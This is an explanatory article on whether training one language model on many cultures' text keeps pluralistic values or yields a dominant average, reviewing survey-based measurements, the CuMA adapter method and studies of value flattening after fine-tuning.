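# Does training one model on all cultures' data produce pluralistic values or a dominant average?

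## What it would mean for one model to keep many cultures' values

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. A handful of companies train such models and offer each one to people all over the world, who disagree about matters such as religion, divorce, obedience and what children owe their parents. The models learn from text written by people around the world, but English dominates that text, and a language like Danish makes up very little of it. Researchers in *pluralistic alignment*, the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with differing values, ask what happens to the values of people who wrote little of the text. Some expect that training one model on everyone's text dilutes those values. Others hold that a single model can store many value systems and produce whichever one fits the situation. A third group thinks the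 outcome is decided late, in the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a huge corpus of text, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to mark the passages as right or wrong, and the model learns to predict a sermon in the same way as an atheist's rebuttal.

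Developers choose how much of each kind of text to use in training. These shares, called *mixture weights*, need not match how much of each kind exists. For example, a developer can train on the same Swahili pages several times or discard most of the English ones.

A pretrained model continues text. In *post-training*, developers teach it to answer questions, first with example responses they have picked and then, usually, with human preferences. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the main model more likely to give responses with high predicted ratings. Far fewer people rate responses than wrote the corpus. The finished assistant's *default* is the answer it gives when the prompt contains nothing about who is asking or which perspective to take.

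### Three kinds of pluralism

The usual definitions come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which separates three things a model might do when people disagree.

A model might present all the reasonable answers together. This is called *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance. Judging answers by how many people agree with them also excludes the views of very small groups, which matters more for minority cultures than for most uses of the idea.

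A model has *steerable pluralism* if it answers faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies, such as a religion, a school of ethics or a country. *Steerability* is how well it does this. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels such as nationality invite stereotypes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) extend this concern in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. If a model changes its answer when told that it speaks for Egyptians, this shows that it responds to the word "Egyptian", but only a comparison with answers from actual Egyptians can show whether it has moved towards what they think.

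A model has *distributional pluralism* if it expresses each view about as often as people in a given population hold it. If 30% of the population holds a view, the model gives that view in about 30 of 100 tries. Somebody must first choose the population, and the right choice is unclear for a general-purpose assistant with users everywhere. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would express common opinions often even when they are harmful.

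A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. It could impersonate a devout villager or a secular city-dweller perfectly on request, yet answer every question like the city-dweller by default. So "keeping" a minority's values could mean that the model expresses them when asked or that it expresses them unprompted, and much of the disagreement over joint training depends on which meaning people have in mind. Research also covers these properties unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they tested and by whose views served as the reference. Ten compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread in countries or regions, and seven tested steering a model towards the views of a country or region. None checked whether a model presents the full range of views within a named country.

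### What a "dominant average" could be

The complaint that a shared model ends up with a dominant average covers at least three different outcomes, and one survey question shows how much they differ. The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in dozens of countries, asks respondents to rate a list of actions from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". The list, reproduced in EMERGE's *World Values Survey Wave 6 2010-2012*, includes dodging a bus fare, divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality. In the raw United States counts from 2017 in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a survey catalogue, about 35% of respondents chose 10 for homosexuality, 17% chose 1 and another 17% chose 5. The mean is about 6.5, but fewer than 9% of respondents chose 6 or 7.

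A model that faithfully reproduced this population's mix of answers would answer 10 about a third of the time and 1 about a sixth of the time. A model that showed *mean collapse* would always answer 6 or 7, and so represent almost nobody. The remaining possibility is *majority anchoring*, in which the model gives everyone the most common answer, here a 10, including people in groups where that answer is rare. "Majority" is used loosely here, since about two thirds of these respondents chose something else. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found both mean collapse and majority anchoring in a single set of experiments, depending on the type of question.

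Each of the two collapsed answers is the best single guess under some way of counting errors. If a guess earns a point only when it equals a respondent's answer, the best guess on the American question is 10. If it loses credit in proportion to its distance from the respondent's answer, the best guess is the median, 7, which 4% of respondents gave. If the errors are squared, the best guess is the mean. Researchers often score models in these ways. Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with exact matches on unordered questions and with distance-based partial credit on ordered ones. They added a separate measure of diversity because agreement can rise while the variety of answers disappears.

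A simpler, invented case separates the outcomes more sharply and brings in unequal amounts of text. Suppose that two communities write all of a model's training data, the larger one 90% of it and the smaller one 10%. Some norm, say that adult children should live with their parents until they marry, has the support of 20% of the larger community and 80% of the smaller one, and the text reflects those shares. A model that has learned the mixture faithfully, as next-piece prediction encourages it to do, and does not know who is asking will endorse the norm with probability

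0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

Once the prompt makes clear which community the asker belongs to, a faithful model would endorse 20% or 80% of the time, depending on the community. A partial clue gives a rate in between. If the asker's wording makes it 50% likely that they belong to the smaller community, the model would endorse half the time.

| Share of answers endorsing the norm | Asker unknown | Asker from the larger community | Asker from the smaller community |
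|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful mixture | 26% | 20% | 80% |
| Same blend for everyone | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Majority-anchored model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bland middle | "it depends", always | "it depends", always | "it depends", always |

The faithful model has lost nothing, but a member of the smaller community who gives no sign of belonging to it will hear that community's usual answer only about one time in four. That person might fairly complain of being outvoted, though the complaint would be about the model's default, which a single sentence of context would correct. Adding context does not help with the majority-anchored model.

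The 26% figure also describes text rather than people. If the two communities were equally large and one published nine times as much, half of the people in a representative sample would endorse the norm. If a developer raised the mixture weight of the community that published less to one half, a faithful model's default would be 50%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

The table also shows why a matching total is poor evidence that a model is faithful. The faithful model and the model with one blend for everyone have the same default, and so would a model that endorsed the norm 29% of the time for the larger community and never for the smaller. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme example, in which two groups of equal size support an option at 80% and 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% exactly right, so the error shows up only when answers are broken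 down by group.

### How researchers measure values

To compare a model's values with people's, most researchers use the World Values Survey (WVS). Since 1981 it has covered more than 120 countries, home to almost 90% of the world's population, and its eighth wave is due to finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Interviewers visit people at home and ask a nationally representative sample of adults the same core questions in translation, according to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*. Most current studies use the seventh wave, which surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that recorded speech and decisions in realistic scenarios might reveal more about people's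 values than a questionnaire, but defends using the survey because no collection of such data yet covers so many countries in a common format with details about each respondent.

To test a model, a researcher gives it a survey question with its answer options, collects many answers or reads off the probability of each option, and compares the result with the share of people who chose each option. One common measure of the gap, total variation distance, is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the invented example, the majority-anchored model is 0.2 from the larger community and 0.8 from the smaller. The average weighted by their shares of the text is 0.26, which obscures the large gap for the smaller community.

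An older measure comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed a worldwide survey of IBM employees from 1967 to 1973 and reduced national differences to a few dimensions. There are now six, including individualism against collectivism and "power distance", the degree to which people accept hierarchy. Researchers have a model fill in the questionnaire and see which countries' scores are closest to its own. Each country's score is a national average, so the method can show that a model is more individualist than Japan but not whether it has dropped the views of a minority within Japan. Some studies that use the WVS also discard variation within countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reduces the answers to one mean per country and moral issue, while acknowledging that this can hide minority views.

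Multiple-choice questions are also unlike ordinary use, and some researchers prefer open-ended text. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write out their replies. A second model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in the real survey. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model can judge the values in a piece of writing, using 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages. A model could do well on this test and still express one-sided values by default.

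### Languages, countries and cultures

Rystrøm and colleagues named no country in their prompts. They used language as a proxy for culture because real users rarely state their nationality. That is reasonable for Danish, but a prompt in Portuguese could come from Portugal or Brazil, whose survey answers differ noticeably. The researchers kept this ambiguity on purpose, to see which country the model leaned toward by default. English is an even weaker proxy for culture. In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) reject the assumption that English carries any single worldview. They also point out that one culture can span several languages, as in the Nordic countries, where the culture is fairly uniform.

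Prompting a model in a particular language does not reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers either. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all since succeeded by newer models. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the models' answers to plain prompts in English differed by 0.31 to 0.36 from those of the people interviewed in each language. Asking in the matching language changed the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14, but the gap narrowed by only 0.012 for Gemini and widened slightly for the other three. This gives some reason to doubt that adding Arabic text to a training corpus would add Arab values, although the study tested how finished models respond to prompts and did not isolate the effect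 of any particular training text.

Naming a country reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because people in the same country hold different values. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that roughly 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. For example, a model that reproduced "the American view" of homosexuality as 6.5 would miss most of the range in Americans' answers. Survey practice adds a smaller distortion. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the WVS questionnaire exists in every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language, so speakers of smaller languages may not have a version in their own.

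Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Wedgwood and colleagues mentioned the country in three ways. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from there narrowed the gap to the human answers by 0.007, asking it to play a person from there by 0.031, and asking it to predict such a person's answer by 0.073. Studies that each used only one of these prompts would have reached different conclusions about how much the model knows of other cultures. Rystrøm and colleagues found instability even when the task stayed the same. When they varied a question's wording, the models' positions agreed with one another less than repeated samples of human respondents do.

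The same model can caricature or flatten cultural differences, depending on the prompt. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far countries' answers lie from their common average and set the human figure at 100%. When the prompt specified only a country, four open models exaggerated the differences between countries to 184–501% of the human level. When the prompt included long invented life stories, the same models flattened the differences to 14–59%. The method probably caused some of the flattening, because the researchers drew the personal details from a fixed list unrelated to the country. They also caution that the human baseline reflects more than culture: countries ran their surveys in different years, translations vary, and people in some places choose the ends of a scale more readily.

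A culture's values also change over time. King's College London found that 33% of the British public considered homosexuality justifiable in 2009, and that the share doubled in just over ten years. A model that matched the 2009 answers would badly misstate British opinion in the early 2020s.

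## The case that joint training dilutes minority values

Early worries that a shared model would drown out smaller cultures rested on examples. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) expected a model trained mostly on one culture's text to shift other cultures' texts towards that culture's mainstream. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training text was over 93% English, by asking it to summarise passages from several countries that each expressed a clear value. It summarised a section of Australia's firearms act as a warning about lost liberties. Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees in a 2015 speech, which GPT-3 summarised as a case for limiting immigration.

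The researchers picked the passages themselves, ran each one three to five times and judged the changes by reading the summaries. Some of the "dominant" American values they compared the summaries with were minority views. For the Merkel speech, they cite a survey in which 32% of Americans thought that immigration increased unemployment. GPT-3 left a manifesto by Indigenous Colombians intact, mostly by repeating it. Summaries can drift towards attitudes common in America, but a handful of cases can't establish how often this happens or why.

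Two studies from 2026 go further. One gives a mathematical reason to expect dilution and proposes a remedy, and the other measures how much variety models lose when researchers train them on survey answers from many countries.

### Why a single peak lands between two groups

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, start from geometry. A model represents a piece of text as a list of m numbers, where m runs into the thousands, so the responses that a group prefers form a cloud of points in m dimensions. Sun and colleagues call two groups *culturally sparse* when

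(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) ≫ m.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two clouds, and Σ is the average of their covariance matrices, which describe how widely each cloud spreads in each direction. The left side is the squared distance between the centres, in units of the clouds' width. In the same units, the average squared distance from a member of a bell-shaped cloud to its own centre is m. The definition therefore requires the two groups' centres to be much further apart than members typically are from their own centre.

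Suppose that a model has to describe both clouds with one bell curve. Training picks the curve that makes the data most probable, which is also the aim of next-piece prediction. Each data point pulls the centre of the curve towards itself in proportion to its distance, and the pulls cancel only at the average of all the data. If the groups supply shares π₁ and π₂ of the data, the centre of the best curve is

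μ* = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂.

An invented question with a 10-point scale illustrates the mean collapse theorem. One community's answers cluster around 2 and another's around 9, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the communities supply equal amounts of data, a single bell curve fitted to all the answers peaks at 5.5, an answer almost nobody gives. Sun and colleagues estimate that when the centres are δ standard deviations apart, the middle answer is roughly 2 exp(−δ²/8) times as common as an answer at either centre. Here δ = 7, so the middle answer is about 230 times rarer.

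When the communities supply unequal shares of the data, the same formula gives a result closer to the larger one outvoting the smaller. If the first community supplies 90% of the data, the peak moves to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7. Members of the larger community might not notice the shift from their usual answer of 2, but 2.7 is far from the smaller community's usual answer of 9.

The curve also widens to cover both communities' answers. In the equal case its variance is 13.25, which is the variance inside each community (1) plus the squared distance between each community and the average (3.5²). Sun and colleagues expect a model in this position to spread its probability over many answers. But this variance exactly equals that of the two communities' answers taken together. The curve puts probability on answers between the communities without reducing the overall spread, so the theorem doesn't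 predict that everyone will get the same answer.

In actual language models, Sun and colleagues attribute the dilution to interference. Examples from one group push the shared parameters in one direction, examples from the other push them back, and the model ends up in between. They infer this from what happens when they give conflicting groups different parameters, rather than measuring the pushes directly.

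### Choosing parameters by question and by user

Their system, CuMA, uses eight *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the main model stays fixed. For each piece of text, a small network called a router receives the model's internal state, which reflects the question, and a numerical encoding of the user's profile, for example "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". The router scores all eight adapters, activates the best two and adds their weighted outputs to the main model's. It learns which adapters to use during training, without anyone assigning them to countries, and a penalty keeps it from sending everyone to the same few.

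The main test uses WorldValuesBench, a dataset that Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) built from the seventh wave of the WVS. It contains more than 20 million examples, each pairing a respondent's demographic details and a question with that respondent's answer. Sun and colleagues took a sample of 500,000 and held some back for testing. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the respondent's. A second score, earth mover's distance, compares the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. It measures how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to make the two match, so a near miss adds less to the score than a distant one.

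| Method, starting from Llama-3.1-8B | Parameters trained | Accuracy | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 32.4% | 0.397 |
| No further training, profile in the prompt | 0% | 37.1% | 0.311 |
| One adapter for everyone (LoRA) | 0.37% | 34.3% | 0.254 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.3% | 0.221 |
| Several adapters, chosen by the text alone (HydraLoRA) | 2.31% | 46.5% | 0.235 |
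| CuMA | 4.15% | 50.5% | 0.187 |

The most important comparison is with full fine-tuning, which trails CuMA by five points. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model, so a shortage of trainable parameters doesn't explain the gap. Sun and colleagues found almost the same gap with a second model, Qwen3-8B. When they blended all eight adapters for every user on that model instead of picking two, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, as one would expect if mixing the groups' parameters does harm.

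CuMA's routing also fits the theory. When users from different groups asked the same question, the adapters the router chose for them overlapped by 76% if the question was about mathematics but by only 18% if it was about values. On combinations of age, sex, education and country that Sun and colleagues had left out of training, CuMA's accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while that of five rival methods fell by between 7.7 and 14.5. The training data did include the countries themselves, though, so this is weaker evidence about wholly unfamiliar cultures.

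Sun and colleagues described their results as "state-of-the-art" in an earlier abstract but as "competitive" in the version published in July 2026.

### Does the theorem explain CuMA's advantage?

The theorem covers only models restricted to a single peak, and language models don't have that restriction. On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option its own probability, so it can put 45% on option 1, 45% on option 10 and little in between. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their bell curve is a simplified stand-in. The next section derives what an unrestricted model learns from mixed data.

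*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) describes a technical exception. A model scores each candidate word by comparing one internal state with a fixed list of numbers for that word. When the lists for several words are closely related, as they are for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", no single internal state can produce certain distributions with several peaks. In the extreme case, if the lists for the answers "1" to "10" lay on a straight line, the model could only make its probabilities rise or fall steadily from one end to the other. But when each list has thousands of numbers, this should seldom limit the model on a survey question with ten answer options.

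Cultures also may not be as far apart as the definition requires. Sun and colleagues report no measurement of the distance between any two groups, and Taras and colleagues' finding that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries suggests the distances are smaller. If two equally large countries divided the variation 80 to 20, their centres would be one standard deviation apart. Two equal bell curves combine into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so here the average would be the most common answer. Adding more dimensions with the same separation wouldn't help meet the definition, because the squared distance would grow only in proportion to m. Some questions do split people into opposing camps, as the American answers on homosexuality show, but those camps live in the same country. CuMA's profiles include religion and age,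 which may distinguish such camps better than nationality does.

A more basic problem is that the theorem's averaging applies to a model that has no information about who is asking. In Sun and colleagues' WorldValuesBench prompts, the user's profile comes before the question, apparently for the fine-tuned baselines as well as for CuMA. With a profile such as "Buddhist, Thailand" in the prompt, a baseline can give different users different answers. If it still does worse than CuMA, the cause could be interference among the shared parameters, or simply that CuMA's training went better.

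Sun and colleagues' ablations, experiments in which they remove one component at a time, help to separate these possibilities. They used Qwen3-8B, which reached 45.5% accuracy and a distance of 0.223 with full fine-tuning.

| Version of CuMA on Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.6% | 0.188 |
| Router does not see the profile | 47.1% | 0.197 |
| Router does not see the profile, no balancing penalty | 45.3% | 0.266 |
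| Router sees the profile, but the prompt is generic | 44.3% | 0.306 |

Hiding the user's profile from the router lowers CuMA's accuracy by 3.6 points, which is most of its lead over full fine-tuning. Routing by user therefore helps predict an individual's answer. But CuMA keeps about three quarters of its improvement in distance, the score that reflects the whole spread of opinion, so most of that improvement must come from something other than separating users by who they are. Removing the profile from the prompt hurts performance more than hiding it from the router, which suggests that much of the cultural adjustment happens when the shared main model processes the profile.

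### High entropy and real disagreement

Sun and colleagues' direct evidence for mean collapse is entropy, which measures how evenly a model divides its probability among the options. Baselines that use one set of parameters for everyone, such as LoRA, had an entropy of about 1.38, compared with 1.17 for CuMA. Sun and colleagues interpret the higher entropy as hedging between conflicting groups.

However, a model should have high entropy when the people it describes disagree, and Sun and colleagues don't report the entropy of the human answers. The amount of disagreement varies by question. Zhao and colleagues calculated how two crude strategies would score on 36 WVS questions. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, always giving the most common answer comes within 0.02 of the human distribution, while giving every option equal probability misses by 0.48. On whether incomes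 should be more equal, giving every option equal probability misses by 0.09, while always giving the most common answer misses by 0.42. Lower entropy would therefore bring a model closer to the human answers on the first question but move it further away on the second.

Poor training could also produce the high entropy. Sun and colleagues don't state their unit, but if they used nats, as is usual in machine learning, four equally likely options have an entropy of 1.386. That would put the baselines close to random guessing on a four-option question. LoRA was also less accurate on Llama-3.1-8B than the same model without fine-tuning but with a profile in its prompt. The adapter may therefore have learned too little for cultural conflict to be the problem.

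CuMA's lower distance counts in its favour, since it shows that the sharper predictions were also closer to people's answers. But it is hard to judge how good a distance of 0.187 is, because Sun and colleagues don't include a random-guessing baseline in their test. The equal split averages a slightly better 0.17 across Zhao and colleagues' 36 questions, but the two samples differ, so this doesn't prove that CuMA does worse than random guessing.

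The researchers also tested open-ended responses, using two collections of people's preferences among chatbot replies. GPT-4o saw each user's profile and judged which response suited that person better. On Qwen3-8B, it preferred CuMA's responses to the original model's in 74.5% to 78.2% of comparisons, while full fine-tuning beat the original model in 63.5% to 68.5%. Five experts largely agreed with GPT-4o on a sample of 100, but they checked responses against the survey profile of the user's culture. A response that stereotyped the user could do well with both GPT-4o and the experts.

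The evidence for interference would be stronger if training a model for one group made its answers worse for another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports a result close to this. It compared models with 63 demographic groups from three countries, then trained an adapter for the Polish model Bielik-11B on the five groups it represented worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. Measured bias fell by 16.8%, and all five groups gained. The worst-represented groups were then elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans, and the authors conclude that the training moved bias around more than it removed it. But other groups would have ranked last once these five improved, so the change in ranking alone doesn't prove that Chinese respondents became worse represented.

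### Flattening after training on survey answers

Zhang and colleagues tested directly for a loss of variety. They asked six open models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, to answer 31 WVS questions as 80 different people from each of 14 countries. The prompts gave each person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on answers from 20 other people per country and repeated the test.

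They scored the results with a single measure of similarity, S. For a question with k ordered options, two answers a and b have similarity

S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1),

so answers one step apart on a four-point scale score two thirds. On unordered questions, S is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. From this they define two quantities:

alignment = average of S(model's answer as a persona, the matching person's answer)

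diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer as one persona, its answer as a persona from another country)

Both measures are scaled from 0 to 100. A model could score high on diversity by answering at random, so more diversity is not always better, and the sensible target is the human figure of 37.9.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity collapsed.

| | Diversity before fine-tuning | After, all 14 countries | After, without US and Australian data | Answers matching the most common human choice | Options used per question |
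|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 47.6% | 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 57.7% | 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 56.5% | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 55.6% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 52.3% | 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 54.8% | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | | | 50.0% | 3.61 |

The last two columns describe the models after fine-tuning on all 14 countries. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the most common human answer 39% to 42% of the time and used between two and three options per question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to anchor on the majority.

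Their figures show more clearly that models concentrate on a few answers than that they lean towards the majority's answer. A model that always gave the most common answer among people would score 100% in the fourth column. Qwen2.5 chose almost exactly one option per question, but nearly half of its answers were not the most common one. On a question about attending religious services, most fine-tuned models concentrated on the most popular answer, which 39% of people chose. But Qwen3, trained without the American and Australian data, favoured an answer that only 6% of people chose.

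On questions with ordered answers, the models came closer to mean collapse. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat", 27% "not very much" and 15% "not at all". Nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "not very much" every time. If the options are numbered from 1 for complete trust to 4 for none, the average human answer is 2.54, which rounds to 3, the option the models chose. "Somewhat" would have done better on Zhang and colleagues' alignment score, so the models weren't simply maximising it.

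### Unequal data or too little data?

Diversity collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment even though their training set was nearly balanced, with between 1,410 and 1,860 examples per country. This suggests that the cause wasn't one culture outnumbering the rest. They also repeated the training without the United States and Australia, to see whether mainstream Western answers were responsible. Diversity still collapsed, and in four of the six models it fell further than with the full data. New Zealand stayed in the data, so the run wasn't free of Western influence, but the collapse clearly didn't depend on American and Australian answers.

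The same run produced a result that doesn't look like Western data crowding out a minority. Zhang and colleagues examined the group of Nigerian respondents whom the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, alignment with this group rose in three models and fell in the other three, by as much as 27% in Qwen2.5. After training without the American and Australian data, it fell in all six. The American and Australian answers may therefore have helped the models match these Nigerians, which would be transfer rather than the interference that the dilution view predicts. However, this is only one group, selected because the models did badly on it, so the result is weak evidence.

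Zhang and colleagues suggest that the flattening comes from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. Training tends to produce internal representations of low *rank*, meaning that they vary in few independent directions. On this account, pretraining leaves only a narrow space for later changes. Fine-tuning has to fit all the cultures into that space, and the strongest signals displace the weaker ones. As evidence, the researchers compared the most active neurons before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the originally active neurons remained in the set, and for most models the newly active set was less than half the size of the old one.

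They present this as an interpretation rather than a rigorous causal test. Counting the most active neurons measures rank only indirectly. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a model that has learned to give everyone the same answer might use fewer neurons regardless of why it learned to.

Scarce data may be a simpler explanation. Twenty people per country are enough to teach a model which answers are popular, but probably not how a married Nigerian trader differs from an unmarried Bolivian teacher. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 answers from 12 countries. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the method Zhang and colleagues used, reduced the spread of the model's answers within each country only from 73% to 68% of the human spread. The two studies measure different kinds of variety, but Ziaei's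 result weakens the claim that pooling cultures in one model must flatten them.

Sun et al. and Zhang et al. each started with a model that had already been through post-training and trained it further, mostly on multiple-choice answers. Neither study tested the effect of adding more Swahili or Arabic text to pretraining.

### Scores that reward the likeliest answer

Some of the loss comes from how researchers score models. As with the American question on homosexuality, a model gets the highest accuracy by always giving the most likely answer. In Ziaei's test, always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the 16 models tested, while ignoring all disagreement within a country. Sun and colleagues report no comparable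 figure, so it is hard to know how much of CuMA's 50.5% score a model could get by always giving the most common answer.

Ziaei also tried to reward variety, but the spread of the Qwen model's answers fell to 21% of the human level. The reward for each answer was its frequency among people in the same country, so an answer that 60% of people gave received twice the reward of one that 30% gave. A model maximises such a reward by always giving the most common answer.

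Scoring explains only part of the lost variety. People with the same profile still disagree, so even a perfect guesser that gives one answer per profile will show less variety than real people. Ziaei calculated that it would keep about 31% of the human spread. The most accurate model in the study, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on WVS answers, kept 70% to 87% in the five Western countries. It kept 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria, less than the perfect guesser would. The dilution view predicts this unequal flattening, which is the best evidence for that view in these studies. But the pretrained version of the model had no such gap between Western and other countries, which suggests that post-training caused it.

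### Why one study found hedging and the other concentration

Zhang and colleagues collected each answer at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always give its most likely option. This can make even a perfect model look uniform. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 90% in another support some norm, and a model has learned both figures exactly. At temperature 0 it answers yes for both countries, so its diversity on this question is zero. Two people picked at random, one from each country, would disagree 42% of the time. The comparison with the human figure of 37.9 therefore understates the models' diversity. The fall in diversity during fine-tuning is still real, because the researchers tested the original models the same way.

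Sun and colleagues examined the probabilities behind the answers, which alone could explain the apparent conflict. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, regardless of who asks. Its entropy is 1.37, almost the same as that of Sun and colleagues' hedging baselines. At temperature 0, it gives everyone the first option, as Zhang and colleagues' models nearly did. The two studies would therefore describe the same model differently, one as undecided and the other as imposing a single view on everyone.

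Sampling at a higher temperature would show whether a model's probabilities are more varied than its usual answers, since a model that spreads its probability across several options will then give varied answers. Ziaei raised the temperature of the 70-billion-parameter model from 0 to 1, the setting at which a model chooses options in proportion to its own probabilities. This changed 3.7% of its answers and left their spread at about half the human level, so the model's probabilities were concentrated as well as its answers. Zhang and colleagues report no such test for their six models, so some of those may still have more variety in their probabilities than in their answers.

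## The case that one model can hold many value systems

Researchers who expect a single model to keep many cultures' values argue that pretraining rewards accurate text prediction. A model that blended conflicting groups would predict their text badly, so training should push it to tell them apart. The mathematics behind this argument also shows where it fails.

### What next-piece prediction rewards

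Pretraining scores a model by *cross-entropy*. Whenever a piece of text comes up, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a confident wrong guess costs far more than a hesitant one. Call everything before that piece the context, s. Let p\*(w | s) be the share of cases in which piece w follows s in the training text, and p(w | s) the model's probability for it. The average penalty in that context is

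−Σ p\*(w | s) log p(w | s) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

H(p\*) is the entropy of the text itself, which no model can reduce. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares. It is the average of log(p\*/p) over the text. Since log x is never more than x − 1, the average of log(p/p\*) is at most Σp − Σp\*, which is at most zero. The divergence is minus this average, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p\*. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states as a proposition that the unique best predictor gives the true distribution for every context that occurs in the data.

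Because this holds for each context separately, conflicting views can coexist. If several groups wrote the text, the true distribution is

p\*(w | s) = Σ P(g | s) p\*(w | g, s),

where the sum runs over the groups and P(g | s) is the probability that a member of group g wrote the context. When the context leaves no doubt about the group, only one term remains, and the best prediction is that group's own distribution, however little the group wrote. The mean collapse theorem reaches a different result because it restricts the model to a single peak.

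The two invented communities from the first section show how strong the incentive to tell communities apart is. One wrote 90% of the text and supports a norm 20% of the time, and the other wrote 10% and supports it 80% of the time. A model that predicts 26% support for everyone has an average penalty of 0.573 per answer, compared with 0.500 for a model that tells the communities apart. Almost 90% of that reduction comes from the smaller community, because the 26% prediction is so far from its actual support. Always predicting the majority's answer would be even worse, since a model that gave support for the norm zero probability would incur an infinite penalty the first time a writer endorsed it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes cross-entropy as a coverage metric because a low score requires some probability on everything that people write.

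Sorensen and colleagues conclude that if the objective makes a model learn how its training population speaks, adding text from a population should help the model represent that population better.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proposition describes an ideal predictor and covers only the model's probabilities. Always choosing the most likely answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests at temperature 0, can hide minority views that the model has learned.

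Real models also fall short of the ideal, which Saunshi and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation, limited data and limits on what the model can express. These problems are likely to hurt small groups most. If the smaller community wrote 1% of the text instead of 10%, telling the two communities apart would reduce the average penalty by only about a ninth as much. A model with too few parameters to learn every pattern would therefore reduce the penalty more by using them on other patterns. The proposition also doesn't cover contexts that never occur in the data, and a survey question addressed to "a 55-year-old from Ethiopia" may well be one.

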